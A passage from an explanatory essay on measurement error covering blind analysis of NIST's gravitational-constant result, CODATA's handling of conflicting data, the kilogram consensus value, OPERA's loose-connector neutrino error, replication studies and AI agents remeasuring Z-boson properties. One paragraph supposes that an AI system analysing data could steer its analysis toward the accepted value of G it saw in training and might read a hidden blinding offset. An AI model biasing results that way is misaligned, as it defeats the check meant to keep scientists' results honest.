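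### The number in the envelope

Schlamminger knew which answer would confirm the BIPM's result, and he worried that he might steer the analysis towards it without noticing. He therefore asked a colleague outside the team, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the measured weights of some of the cylinders and seal that number in an envelope. Every value of G the team calculated was then off by an amount only Abbott could work out.

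In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. Pumps leave a little gas in the chamber, and a tiny temperature difference can make this gas push on the balance. He kept the envelope closed for another two years. If he had already seen an answer he liked, he might not have looked for such an effect.

He opened it on 11 July 2024, during a talk at a conference in Colorado. For the NIST value to match the BIPM's, the secret number had to be large and negative. It was negative but too large in magnitude, so the NIST value came out well below the BIPM's.

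### What blind analysis can and cannot do

In a blind analysis, the analysts work without a number they need for the final result. They decide which data to keep and which corrections to apply, and only then add the missing number.

This guards against a bias that can arise even when every correction is valid. Suppose the accepted value of a constant is 100 ppm too high, and a new experiment has two faults, one that raises its result by 100 ppm and one that lowers it by 100 ppm. The faults cancel, so the result is correct, but it is 100 ppm below the accepted value. The experimenter looks for a fault that would make the result too low, finds the second one and corrects it. The result now matches the accepted value, so the experimenter stops looking and publishes a number that is 100 ppm too high. If a secret number had hidden the result, the experimenter would have had no reason to stop there.

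Hiding the result also removes the temptation to discard a day of inconvenient data, or to stop measuring once the average looks right. Feynman suspected the physicists who came after Millikan of these habits.

Blinding does not correct systematic error. If G is the true value, s the systematic error and b the shift caused by the secret number, the analysts see G + s + b. When they open the envelope, they can subtract b, which leaves G + s. Blinding would not have fixed Millikan's results, because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air.

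The same precaution would work for an AI system that analyses data. Its training data almost certainly included the accepted value of G, so it could steer its analysis towards that value, as a person could. Researchers would have to keep the secret number where the system can't read it, which is easier with a paper envelope than with a file on the same network.

### Four standard uncertainties from the BIPM, one from CODATA

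The team published its result in the journal *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the value as 6.67387 ± 0.00038, a relative uncertainty of 57 ppm. The table compares it with other results. The last column shows each difference divided by the combined standard uncertainty of the two values.

| Result | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Standard uncertainty | Distance from NIST's value |
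|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 | 3.7 |
| BIPM, corrected 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 | 4.1 |
| Chinese group, 2018, higher result | 6.67448 | 0.00008 | 1.6 |
| Chinese group, 2018, lower result | 6.67418 | 0.00008 | 0.8 |
| CODATA, 2018 and 2022 | 6.67430 | 0.00015 | 1.1 |
| NIST, 2026 | 6.67387 | 0.00038 | – |

The new value agrees with CODATA's but is 0.00167, or 250 ppm, below the BIPM's second result. (NIST's announcement gives 0.0235%, or 235 ppm, which does not match the corrected BIPM value.) The true conflict is probably a little larger than four standard uncertainties, because both teams used the same balance and some of their shared errors should cancel out in the difference.

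NIST's lower result narrows the possible causes of the disagreement, though it does not show which laboratory was wrong. If the balance's design had caused the BIPM's high result, or if gravity behaved unusually in this arrangement of masses, NIST should have found a high value too. The cause is more likely something that differed between the laboratories, such as the temperature, the distance measurements, or the parts and software that NIST replaced.

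The gas effect is one possible explanation for the gap, but it looks too small. At NIST, the gas produced a torque of about 1.4 piconewton metres, which is 45 ppm of the gravitational torque with the copper cylinders (about 31,200 piconewton metres) and less than a fifth of the gap. Schlamminger also thinks the gas is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but he cannot calculate its effect in France because he knows little about the temperatures and the vacuum there.

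Anyone who looks up the result may find a different value, 6.67366 ± 0.00020, in the abstract on NIST's online record of the paper, *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026). The record also gives the relative uncertainty as 3 ppm, although its figures imply 30 ppm, and it omits an author listed in NIST's announcement. It is probably based on an earlier draft. A person or AI system that relied on it would calculate that the result differs from the BIPM value by 7.3 standard uncertainties and from the CODATA value by 2.6.

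After the envelope was opened, the uncertainty grew from a preliminary 24.1 ppm in 2024 to a final figure more than twice that. The main reason seems to be that the team's results disagree. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) lists the four values from the team's paper. With copper cylinders, the team obtained 6.67364 from the electrostatic method and 6.67402 from the free twist. With sapphire, they obtained 6.67264 and 6.67364, respectively. The two electrostatic values differ by 151 ppm, about 3.4 times their combined uncertainty, although NIST's announcement calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical.

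The team could not explain this scatter, so they added a "dark uncertainty" to cover it. In a passage that Starts With a Bang quotes, they call the larger total "a more complete accounting of systematic limits". That is a good reason to widen an error bar, but they decided to do so after they knew their result, and the wider error bar brought it into agreement with CODATA's. Blinding protects only choices made before the envelope is opened, so a reviewer should ask for a list of everything that changed afterwards.

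### How CODATA combines experiments that disagree

The CODATA task group finds its recommended values by least squares. It chooses the values that minimise

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̂)²/uᵢ²,

where xᵢ is a measured result, uᵢ its standard uncertainty and x̂ the value that the adjustment predicts for it. When there is only one constant to find, and the experiments are independent, the answer is an average in which each result has a weight of 1/uᵢ².

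For example, the weighted average of the NIST result and the BIPM's second result is 6.67529. This is much closer to the BIPM's value because the BIPM's smaller uncertainty gives it 5.6 times the weight. The formula gives the average an uncertainty of 0.00015. This is smaller than that of either experiment, even though the two contradict each other, because the formula treats the stated uncertainties as correct.

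To detect such conflicts, the task group calculates each result's normalised residual, which is the difference between the result and the adjusted value, divided by the result's uncertainty. In the example, the residuals are −3.7 for NIST and +1.6 for the BIPM. If the largest residual is well above 2, the task group can multiply all the uncertainties by an expansion factor that brings it down to 2. Here the factor would be about 1.9, and the uncertainty of the average would grow to 0.00028 to reflect the conflict. The average itself would stay the same, because the factor changes all the weights in proportion, so any error in the results would still affect it.

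Data on constants other than G also need their uncertainties enlarged. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), which describes the 2022 adjustment, reports that the main calculation used 133 input data to find 79 constants. The first attempt gave a χ² of 109.6. A value that large would have had a probability of 0.001% if all the stated uncertainties had been right. The task group then multiplied the uncertainties of data on simple atoms by 1.7 and those of data on the fine-structure constant by 2.5, and χ² fell to an unremarkable 44.2.

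The task group treats G separately because the 16 available measurements are unconnected to any other data. It multiplies their uncertainties by 3.9. The BIPM's second result appears to have determined this factor. That result is 0.00124 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² above the recommended value, which is 7.75 times its stated uncertainty but 1.99 times its expanded uncertainty. Without the expansion, the recommended value would have had an uncertainty of only about 6 ppm.

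Choosing the factor involves judgement. For the 2010 adjustment, the task group had 11 values of G and used a factor of 14, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012). It chose 14 so that the lowest and highest results would differ from the recommended value by about twice its uncertainty. The largest normalised residual was 10.8, so the rule that gives the present factor of 3.9 would have required a factor of only about 5.4. The official uncertainty would then have been about 46 ppm instead of the published 120 ppm.

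The next adjustment will use data available by 31 December 2026, according to CODATA's *Mission and objectives*, so NIST's result arrived in time. If the task group treated it as one more independent measurement with its published uncertainty, the recommended value would fall by about 0.000004, too little to change any digit that CODATA prints. Least squares gives a small weight to a team that reports a large uncertainty, even if the uncertainty is large because the team looked harder for errors. Removing the BIPM's second result would have a bigger effect, since Kumar's average without it is 6.67423, lower than CODATA's value by half of CODATA's uncertainty.

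### A reanalysis without a cause

Kumar's paper, from October 2026, asks by how much the stated uncertainties of the 16 measurements are too small. It takes a single factor λ for all of them and calculates the λ that makes the observed scatter most probable. The answer is

λ = √(Q/N),

where N is the number of measurements and Q is the sum of their squared normalised residuals, with allowance for errors that some of them share. Q should be about 15 if the uncertainties are right. It is 195.7, so λ is √(195.7/16), or about 3.5.

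CODATA's factor of 3.9 comes from the single worst result and Kumar's 3.5 comes from all the results together, so their closeness is reassuring. It shows that the experiments are inconsistent and that CODATA's correction is reasonable. It is not independent evidence about G, because both factors come from the same 16 experiments. When Kumar leaves out the BIPM's second result, which is the most extreme, λ is still about 3.0, so removing that experiment would not resolve the inconsistency.

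Kumar then tests whether the new NIST values agree with the older ones, and the result depends on which uncertainties are assumed to be too small. If the stated uncertainties are all correct, a mismatch this large has a probability of about one in 80 million. If NIST's uncertainties are too small by the same factor as the older ones, the probability is 38%, and the mismatch needs no explanation. If only the older uncertainties are too small, the probability is about one in four million. Kumar prefers to apply the factor to both, partly because the four NIST values scatter about 2.9 times as much as their uncertainties allow. This is sensible, although the dark uncertainty that NIST added to its final value already covers some of that scatter.

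Neither Kumar nor CODATA has found a physical cause for the disagreement, but Kumar found a pattern in the NIST data that may lead to one. In all four sets of matched measurements, the free twist gave a larger torque than the electrostatic method, by about 1.9 piconewton metres. The difference was roughly the same for copper and sapphire, although the gravitational torque with sapphire is less than half as large. A wrong calibration should have produced a difference proportional to the torque, so a small constant torque from some unknown source fits the data better. Kumar cannot tell which of the two methods it affects, and all four differences come from one apparatus.

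An experimenter could test the idea by changing the distance between the cylinders. If the extra torque is constant, the two methods should disagree about G by 137 ppm when the gravitational torque is 14,000 piconewton metres and by 31 ppm when it is 62,000. If a calibration is wrong instead, they should disagree by about 67 ppm at every distance.

### The kilogram: agreeing on a value before the experiments agree

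For the kilogram, metrologists cannot wait until they understand every disagreement between realisations, because laboratories issue calibration certificates all the time. A weight certified in Japan should match one certified in France. If each national laboratory relied on its own realisation of the kilogram, the differences would pass into the certificates.

According to BIPM, the consultative committee for mass (CCM) in 2017 asked every national laboratory with a realisation of the kilogram to adopt a common consensus value, and planned a new comparison of the realisations about every two years. This is to continue until the scatter between them is compatible with their stated uncertainties.

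In each of these key comparisons, the laboratories use their own Kibble balances or silicon spheres to determine the masses of one-kilogram standards. Scientists at the BIPM weigh the standards against one another to find how far apart the laboratories' kilograms are, then calculate a reference value. In the second comparison, this value was a weighted mean of the results, according to BIPM's *Completion of the second key comparison of kilogram realizations* (2023).

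Ten institutes took part in the third comparison, between September 2024 and December 2025. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026* lists six that used Kibble balances, one in China that used a related device called a joule balance, and three that used silicon spheres. If the comparison had used only Kibble balances, a fault common to that method would have shifted the average without making the results disagree.

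The third consensus value rests on all three comparisons and has been in force since 1 March 2026. It is 1 kg − 12 µg, so a weight certified as exactly one kilogram on the old prototype-based scale now has a mass 12 µg lower. The second consensus value was 5 µg higher than the third, so laboratories that had adopted it subtract 5 µg from their values, and those still using the prototype-based scale subtract 12 µg. The standard uncertainty remains 20 µg.

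This change could go smoothly even though the realisations still disagree. Everyone knew the procedure in advance, so no laboratory had to admit that its experiment was wrong. Everyone also makes the same correction from the same date, so weights that matched before still match. The correction is small, at five parts in a billion. That is a quarter of the stated uncertainty, so a certificate that allowed for that uncertainty was not misleading before the change. The relative gap between the two measurements of G is 50,000 times larger than this correction.

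Under this arrangement, a laboratory whose realisation is better than all the others still has to issue certificates based on the average. If most realisations share an error, the consensus value will share it too. Metrologists accept these drawbacks because their main aim, for now, is for everyone's kilogram to be the same. The exact definition remains in place, so better experiments can correct the consensus value later.

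There is much less need for everyone to adopt the same value of G. Hardly anybody needs it to the fifth digit, and Terry Quinn, who led the BIPM measurements, told Scientific American that CODATA's value is good enough for most purposes for now. If the recommended value fell by 60 ppm, the official mass of the Earth in kilograms would rise by 60 ppm, but satellite orbits would not change.

### Who decides, and what a proposer has to supply

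The CODATA task group, which works closely with the BIPM but is not part of it, sets the recommended value of G. It normally revises its values every four years, and scientists use them because they trust its review of the evidence. The CCM coordinates the consensus value of the kilogram, using results from laboratories that have their own realisations. Only the member states of the General Conference could change the definition of the kilogram.

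An outsider can influence the value of G most directly with a new measurement, reported with a full list of its sources of uncertainty, including any it shares with earlier experiments. *Adjusting the Values of the Fundamental Constants* (Mohr and Taylor, 2001), written by two members of the task group at the time, explains that the group wants the quantity the experimenters measured, before anyone has combined it with old values of other constants. For example, someone who measures an X-ray wavelength with a silicon crystal should supply the ratio of the wavelength to the spacing of the crystal's atoms. If they supplied only the wavelength, an outdated spacing could enter the adjustment unnoticed, much as Millikan's value for the electron's charge once entered the values for X-ray wavelengths.

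A proposer without a laboratory can look for a fault in an existing experiment. To change the official value, they would have to calculate the size and direction of the fault's effect and persuade either the original team or the task group. AI systems may be well suited to this work, but the work depends on what the experimenters recorded. For example, even the physicist who discovered the gas effect and has the original balance cannot work out how much the effect changed the BIPM's result.

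Rothleitner and Schlamminger describe a proposal by Muravyov and colleagues to replace CODATA's average with a "preferential median", which is less sensitive to outliers. This median is 6.674486, with an uncertainty of 0.000048, a third of CODATA's. It is almost identical to the higher of the two Chinese results from 2018, but the lower one, from the same group, differs from it by more than six times the new uncertainty. Even a better statistical method cannot determine which of the two is closer to the true value, so the small uncertainty is hard to believe.

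A claim that the law of gravity is wrong would not fit into the procedure. According to Mohr and Taylor, the adjustment assumes established theory, and the task group tests this assumption by checking whether different methods of determining the same constant agree. For G, the results disagree, and NIST considers an overlooked experimental error the most likely reason. Someone who attributes the disagreement to the law of gravity would have to predict how the measured value depends on something an experimenter can vary, such as the distance between the masses.

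An outsider can change the official kilogram only through one of the participating laboratories. Suppose someone showed that a laboratory's result was 30 µg too high, and the laboratory agreed and corrected it in the next comparison. If all ten results had equal weight, their average would fall by 3 µg, and a consensus value that gave equal weight to three comparisons would fall by 1 µg. Even a correct and important discovery would therefore change the official kilogram very little at first, and so would a false one that fooled a single laboratory.

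## Neutrinos that seemed faster than light: an instrument fault

In September 2011 the team running OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would in a vacuum. If correct, this would contradict special relativity. Five months later the team announced two faults in its timing equipment, a badly connected optical fibre and a clock running at the wrong rate. After correction, the neutrinos' speed agreed with the speed of light.

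### What OPERA timed

Neutrinos rarely interact with matter, so a beam of them can pass through the 730 kilometres of rock between CERN and Gran Sasso. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The team had built OPERA to study how neutrinos change from one type into another, and used the same beam to measure their speed.

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team timed the neutrinos. At CERN, protons hit a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds and produced short-lived particles that decayed into neutrinos. Any proton in a pulse could have led to a given neutrino, so the team could not time neutrinos individually. Instead, it recorded the shape of each proton pulse, added up the shapes, and looked for the time shift that best matched the total to the arrival times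 of about 16,000 neutrinos.

Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and an error would have had to be 18 metres to produce the effect. Both sites kept time with GPS receivers and caesium clocks, which the Swiss metrology institute calibrated in 2008 and the German one checked in 2011. GPS signals do not reach a detector under a mountain, so a clock on the surface sent a pulse every millisecond down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. According to the team's calibration, the pulse took 40,996 nanoseconds to reach OPERA's own clock, and the analysis allowed for this delay.

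The team did a blind analysis, using outdated calibrations from 2006 that gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. They applied the up-to-date corrections only when all the calibrations were complete. The corrections totalled −987.8 nanoseconds, which left an early arrival of 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) nanoseconds. The combined uncertainty is √(6.9² + 7.4²), or 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard uncertainties from zero. It implied that neutrinos were faster than light by 25 parts per million, or about 7.4 kilometres per second.

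The team presented the result cautiously. The paper's title does not mention light, and its conclusion offers no theory. Adam and colleagues wrote that no known systematic error could explain the effect and that they would keep looking for unknown ones.

### A repeat with shorter pulses

One possible weakness was that the team had matched neutrinos to long proton pulses statistically. Between 22 October and 6 November 2011, CERN supplied pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that the team could match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. The 20 neutrinos that passed the selection arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. In November the team published a refined analysis of the main data, which gave 57.8 nanoseconds.

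The short pulses showed that the matching was sound, but the early arrival could have been a timing error, because the time signal still went through the same fibre to the same clock.

### Conflicts with other established results

By then theorists had raised a serious objection. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, argued that a neutrino travelling faster than light would lose energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. Each pair would take about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy. The loss rises so steeply with energy that, if one treats it as continuous, a neutrino that starts with energy E₀ arrives with an energy E given by

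1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵.

For the speed and distance in OPERA's claim, E_T is about 12.5 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit of particle energy). A neutrino that started with 10 GeV would arrive with about 9.4 GeV, and one that started with 40 GeV would arrive with just under 12.5 GeV. Almost none should have arrived with more than 12.5 GeV, yet OPERA's paper reports a group of neutrinos with an average energy of 42.9 GeV.

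ICARUS, a rival detector in the same underground laboratory, was well suited to test this prediction. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation*, counted 308 neutrino events of one common type. They expected 315 if the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light and 98 if OPERA was right. They also found no electron-positron pairs of the predicted kind, although the speed OPERA reported implied 7.4 million. The test did not time the neutrinos' flight, so a fault in OPERA's clocks could not have affected it.

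Whether faster-than-light neutrinos would lose energy this way did depend on the theory. *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints on the neutrino velocity* (2011) concludes that the energy loss follows from very general assumptions and is hard to avoid. But *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes an exception, in which a neutrino's energy and momentum are related as they are for light. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) describes another, in which the top speed of both neutrinos and electrons depends on the density of the matter around them.

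The second exception would also avoid a conflict with the evidence from a supernova. In 1987 detectors picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, within hours of its light. If they had travelled 25 parts per million faster than light, they would have arrived about four years before it. But those neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's and had crossed nearly empty space. OPERA's result could still be right if the extra speed grew sharply with energy, although OPERA saw no clear difference between neutrinos averaging 13.9 and 42.9 GeV.

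An earlier American experiment, MINOS, had measured an excess speed of 51 ± 29 parts per million. This was compatible with both the speed of light and OPERA's value, so it did not help in choosing between them.

Together these results made an error in OPERA's measurement much more likely than a failure of relativity. Anyone defending the claim had to accept an unusual law for neutrino speeds as well as the timing result. But these other results did not show where in the apparatus the error was.

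### The fibre and the clock

The team measured the fibre's delay again in December 2011 and February 2012. The connector that joined the fibre to OPERA's clock was not fully screwed in, so too little light got through, and the receiver took longer to register each pulse. The time signal therefore reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds later than the team had assumed, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

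The other fault had the opposite effect, making neutrinos seem to arrive late. OPERA's clock was reset every 0.6 seconds. Between resets it relied on an internal oscillator that gained about 124 nanoseconds per second, so the error could reach 74 nanoseconds before the next reset. The corrected result for the main data was 6.5 ± 7.4 (statistical) ± about 8 (systematic) nanoseconds, down from 57.8. If the fibre accounted for 73 nanoseconds, the oscillator must have offset roughly 20 of them.

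*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) confirmed the shift without using the beam or the distance to CERN. The Large Volume Detector (LVD), about 160 metres from OPERA, has its own clocks. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, occasionally pass horizontally through both detectors, and the difference between the two recorded times should stay the same over time. In 306 such events, the difference averaged 668 ± 4 nanoseconds from about August 2008 to December 2011, and 595 ± 8 nanoseconds before and after that period. LVD's three clocks had stayed synchronised with one another, so the change of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds must have come from OPERA.

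The muons are better evidence that the fault existed than of its exact size. The average for May to August 2008 was 628 nanoseconds, between the two levels, and Agafonova and colleagues counted those months as part of the good period. Without those months, the shift would be about 90 nanoseconds.

In March 2012, a few weeks after OPERA announced the two faults, the ICARUS team published its own timing of the short pulses in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012). Its seven neutrinos were enough to distinguish an arrival 60 nanoseconds early from no early arrival. ICARUS shared the timing equipment at CERN, the GPS link and much of the distance survey with OPERA, but had its own detector, electronics and path for the time signal from the surface. The team had calibrated that path in December 2011. An error in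 the GPS link would have affected both experiments, but the loose connector affected only OPERA.

CERN supplied another two weeks of short pulses in May 2012. This time a new system monitored the fibre delay and the oscillator (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity … using the 2012 dedicated data*). *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector in the CNGS beam* (2012) gives the ICARUS result from the same run. In the table, the first uncertainty is statistical and the second, if there is one, is systematic.

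| Measurement | Early arrival (nanoseconds) | Effect of the loose connector |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long pulses, September 2011 | 60.7 ± 6.9 ± 7.4 | present |
| OPERA, short pulses, November 2011 | 62.1 ± 3.7 | present |
| ICARUS, the same short pulses | 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 | absent |
| OPERA, long pulses, corrected | 6.5 ± 7.4 ± 8 | corrected |
| OPERA, short pulses, corrected | −1.9 ± 3.7 | corrected |
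| OPERA, May 2012 | 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 | absent |
| ICARUS, May 2012 | 0.1 ± 0.7 ± 2.4 | absent |

LVD timed 48 neutrinos in the same run. *Measurement of the velocity of neutrinos from the CNGS beam* (Razeto, 2012) reports that their speed differed from that of light by less than 3.8 parts per million, or about 9 nanoseconds in arrival time. These experiments were not fully independent because they all relied on the timing at CERN. But a shared error could explain their agreement with the speed of light only if it happened to cancel a real difference.

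### Why months of checking missed the fault

The team had spent about six months checking the result before announcing it. It had measured the fibre's delay both by sending signals in each direction through a pair of fibres and by carrying a caesium clock between the two ends. The two methods agreed, and the team allowed only 1 nanosecond of systematic error for the fibre. But these measurements dated from 2006 and 2007, and the muons show that the delay changed in 2008.

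The fault was already present when the team collected all the neutrino data, from 2009 to 2011, so the results agreed across the three years, between day and night, and between summer and the other seasons. The German institute's check in 2011 covered the GPS link between CERN and the surface at Gran Sasso, but not the fibre leading underground. The team also shifted simulated data by a known amount, and the analysis recovered the shift to within 0.3 nanoseconds. Like any planted signal, the shift tested only the steps after the point where the team inserted it.

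The six-sigma significance could not reveal the fault either, because the team calculated it assuming that the list of systematic errors was complete. The fibre's real error was about 70 times the value in that list. Blinding did not help, because the fibre's delay was not among the values the team updated at the end.

### Was it found because it was surprising?

Millikan's error in the electron's charge lasted two decades, while OPERA's fault became known five months after the announcement. One explanation is that physicists look much harder for mistakes in a result that contradicts a law than in one that agrees with their expectations. OPERA's claim got attention quickly. Cohen and Glashow replied within days, CERN rearranged its beam within weeks, and a rival team prepared its detector to time the same neutrinos.

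The oscillator fault also fits this explanation. With the fibre properly connected, the oscillator would have made the neutrinos seem about 15 nanoseconds late. That is only 1.4 times the combined uncertainty, so the team would probably have reported agreement with the speed of light, and nobody would have had much reason to inspect the oscillator.

But scrutiny alone does not explain why the fault was found so quickly. The team already knew its result was extraordinary during the six months of checks that missed the fault. Measuring the fibre again made the difference. The team could do this because the apparatus was still in place, and other detectors nearby could time the same beam or the same muons. Physicists had no second method precise enough to test Millikan's value until the X-ray work, and the BIPM's high value for the gravitational constant remains unexplained even after ten years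 of work with the original balance.

The connector fault went unnoticed for three years because it did not matter until somebody used the detector to measure speed, not because its effect matched anyone's expectations. For its main work, OPERA accepted neutrinos that arrived within 20 microseconds of the expected time, a margin more than 250 times larger than the fibre's error.

### What an AI system could have found in the data

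An AI system given OPERA's recorded times and the team's list of delays in September 2011 could have concluded that neutrinos travel faster than light without making any error in its calculations. A constant extra delay in the fibre shifts all the recorded times by the same amount, as a real early arrival would, so no analysis of those times could have told the two apart. The oscillator fault would have made the times drift, but only by about 6 nanoseconds between the two long pulses in each pair, which CERN sent 50 milliseconds apart. That drift was too small to see against the statistical error.

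The system could still have found good reasons for doubt. OPERA had recorded the energies of some of its neutrinos, and Cohen and Glashow's calculation shows that the highest energies were hard to reconcile with the claimed speed. If the system had also had LVD's records, it could have found the shift in the muon times years earlier. The physicists who eventually found those muons had started by looking for large cosmic-ray showers, but an AI system could routinely make such comparisons between archives. The calibration records also gave reason for doubt, because the fibre's delay had last been measured before any of the neutrino data were collected. An AI system could have pointed this out and recommended a new measurement, but somebody at Gran Sasso would still have had to make it.

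## Repeating published results, by people and by AI agents

OPERA's team repeated its neutrino measurement within two months and got the same wrong answer, because the time signal still came through the loose connector. How much a repetition proves depends on what it leaves unchanged. AI agents (systems that write and run their own code over many steps) can now repeat an analysis in hours, but they usually reuse the original data.

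### Rerunning, reanalysing and collecting new data

The easiest way to repeat a study is to rerun the original analysis on the original data. If the same numbers come out, the result is reproducible. If they don't, something went wrong between the analysis and publication. Somebody may have mistyped a number, lost a file or changed the program after writing the paper. But if the program drops half the participants by mistake, it will drop them again, and the rerun will produce the same wrong number.

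In a reanalysis, a researcher analyzes the same data differently, for example by writing new code from the description in the paper or by making other reasonable choices, such as leaving out extreme values. This can reveal programming mistakes, false assumptions and conclusions that depend on one arbitrary choice. It could not have revealed OPERA's loose connector, because that fault was in the equipment that produced the data.

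A replication collects new data with its own random error, so a fluke seldom happens twice. It also exposes a systematic error if the new experiment does not share it, as ICARUS did for OPERA. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses "robustness" for tests that analyze the same data in other ways and "replicability" for tests with new data.

### Large replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals' 2008 issues. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were, on average, about half as large as those in the original studies.

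Cancer biologists had similar trouble. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers, but had completed only 50, from 23 papers, when it reported in 2021. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for another laboratory to design a repeat without asking the authors. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. Only 46% of the effects passed more of the project's criteria for success than they failed.

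The largest recent results come from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) selected papers at random from 54 journals in fields such as economics, education and psychology. Volunteers then chose the ones they were able to repeat, which made the final sample less random. The team tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, using the original materials where possible, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The replications used samples large enough to give the median replication a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

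The replication found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers, no significant effect for 40%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original results to 0.10 in the replications. Correlation measures the strength of a relationship and runs from 0 to 1 for effects in the original direction.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions. The strictest in practice required the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, and 29% of papers met it. The most lenient required only that an effect remain when the old and new data were pooled, and 75% met it.

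SCORE also tested whether researchers could reproduce published numbers from the original data. The Center for Open Science reports that the researchers reproduced about half of the claims precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately. They succeeded more often with recent papers and with papers from journals that required data sharing. An AI agent may therefore fail to reproduce a published number only because the study was badly documented.

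### Why a failed replication does not refute the original

Suppose the true correlation between two quantities is 0.10. The median original study in SCORE had 206 observations, and a correlation from a sample of that size must exceed about 0.14 to be significant. About 30% of such studies would exceed that threshold by chance, and each would overstate the correlation by at least a third. If journals publish only significant results, readers see only these overestimates.

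Now a second team repeats the study with 545 observations, the median for SCORE's replications. With that sample, the team would detect a true correlation of 0.25 almost every time but would miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time. A miss would count as a failed replication, even though the original authors were right that the effect exists and wrong only about its size.

The replication may also have tested something slightly different. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that showed people pictures or statements of President Obama. A team that repeats it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurred. The second team may also have made a mistake.

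Something like this probably explains part of the 10% of papers with a significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the original effects had been real, chance would have produced such a result for only about 2.5% of papers. In the remaining cases, either the circumstances mattered or one of the two studies had a systematic error, and the replication alone is not enough to tell which.

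A successful replication can also mislead, because the old and new studies may share a systematic error. Millikan's five values for the viscosity of air presumably shared one.

### AI agents remeasure the Z boson

Archived particle physics data are convenient for testing AI agents because physicists have already published precise results from them. ALEPH was a detector at the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which CERN ran until 2000. CMS is a detector at CERN's current collider. Data from both detectors are publicly available.

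In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex remeasure thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. The agents wrote all the code and processed 1.37 million collisions that ALEPH recorded in 1994. Physicists directed them step by step and approved the main decisions, such as which collisions to keep. While checking the agents' plots, the physicists noticed too many particles in one direction and traced the excess to a region of the detector. At the end they compared the result with ALEPH's published measurement in all 42 intervals of thrust. But the agents had received the published paper at the start, along with older analysis code and internal notes, so a match could not show that the agents would have found the right answer without the paper.

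In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more freedom. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received a short request, the data, simulated collisions and general instructions on how physicists organise an analysis. For the ALEPH work they could also search several hundred of that experiment's papers and theses. They planned the measurement, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report, while other agents reviewed each stage. A person had to approve the work before the agents could see the full result. Each analysis took about ten hours.

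The agents completed five analyses with ALEPH data and one with CMS data. Moreno and colleagues compare nine of the resulting values with published ones. Most concern the Z boson, a particle that LEP produced in large numbers. The fourth column of the table gives the difference between the two values divided by their combined uncertainty, and the last shows how many times larger the agents' uncertainty was than the published one.

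| Quantity | Published | AI agents | Difference in combined uncertainties | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
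| Share of hadronic Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Asymmetry in the direction of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
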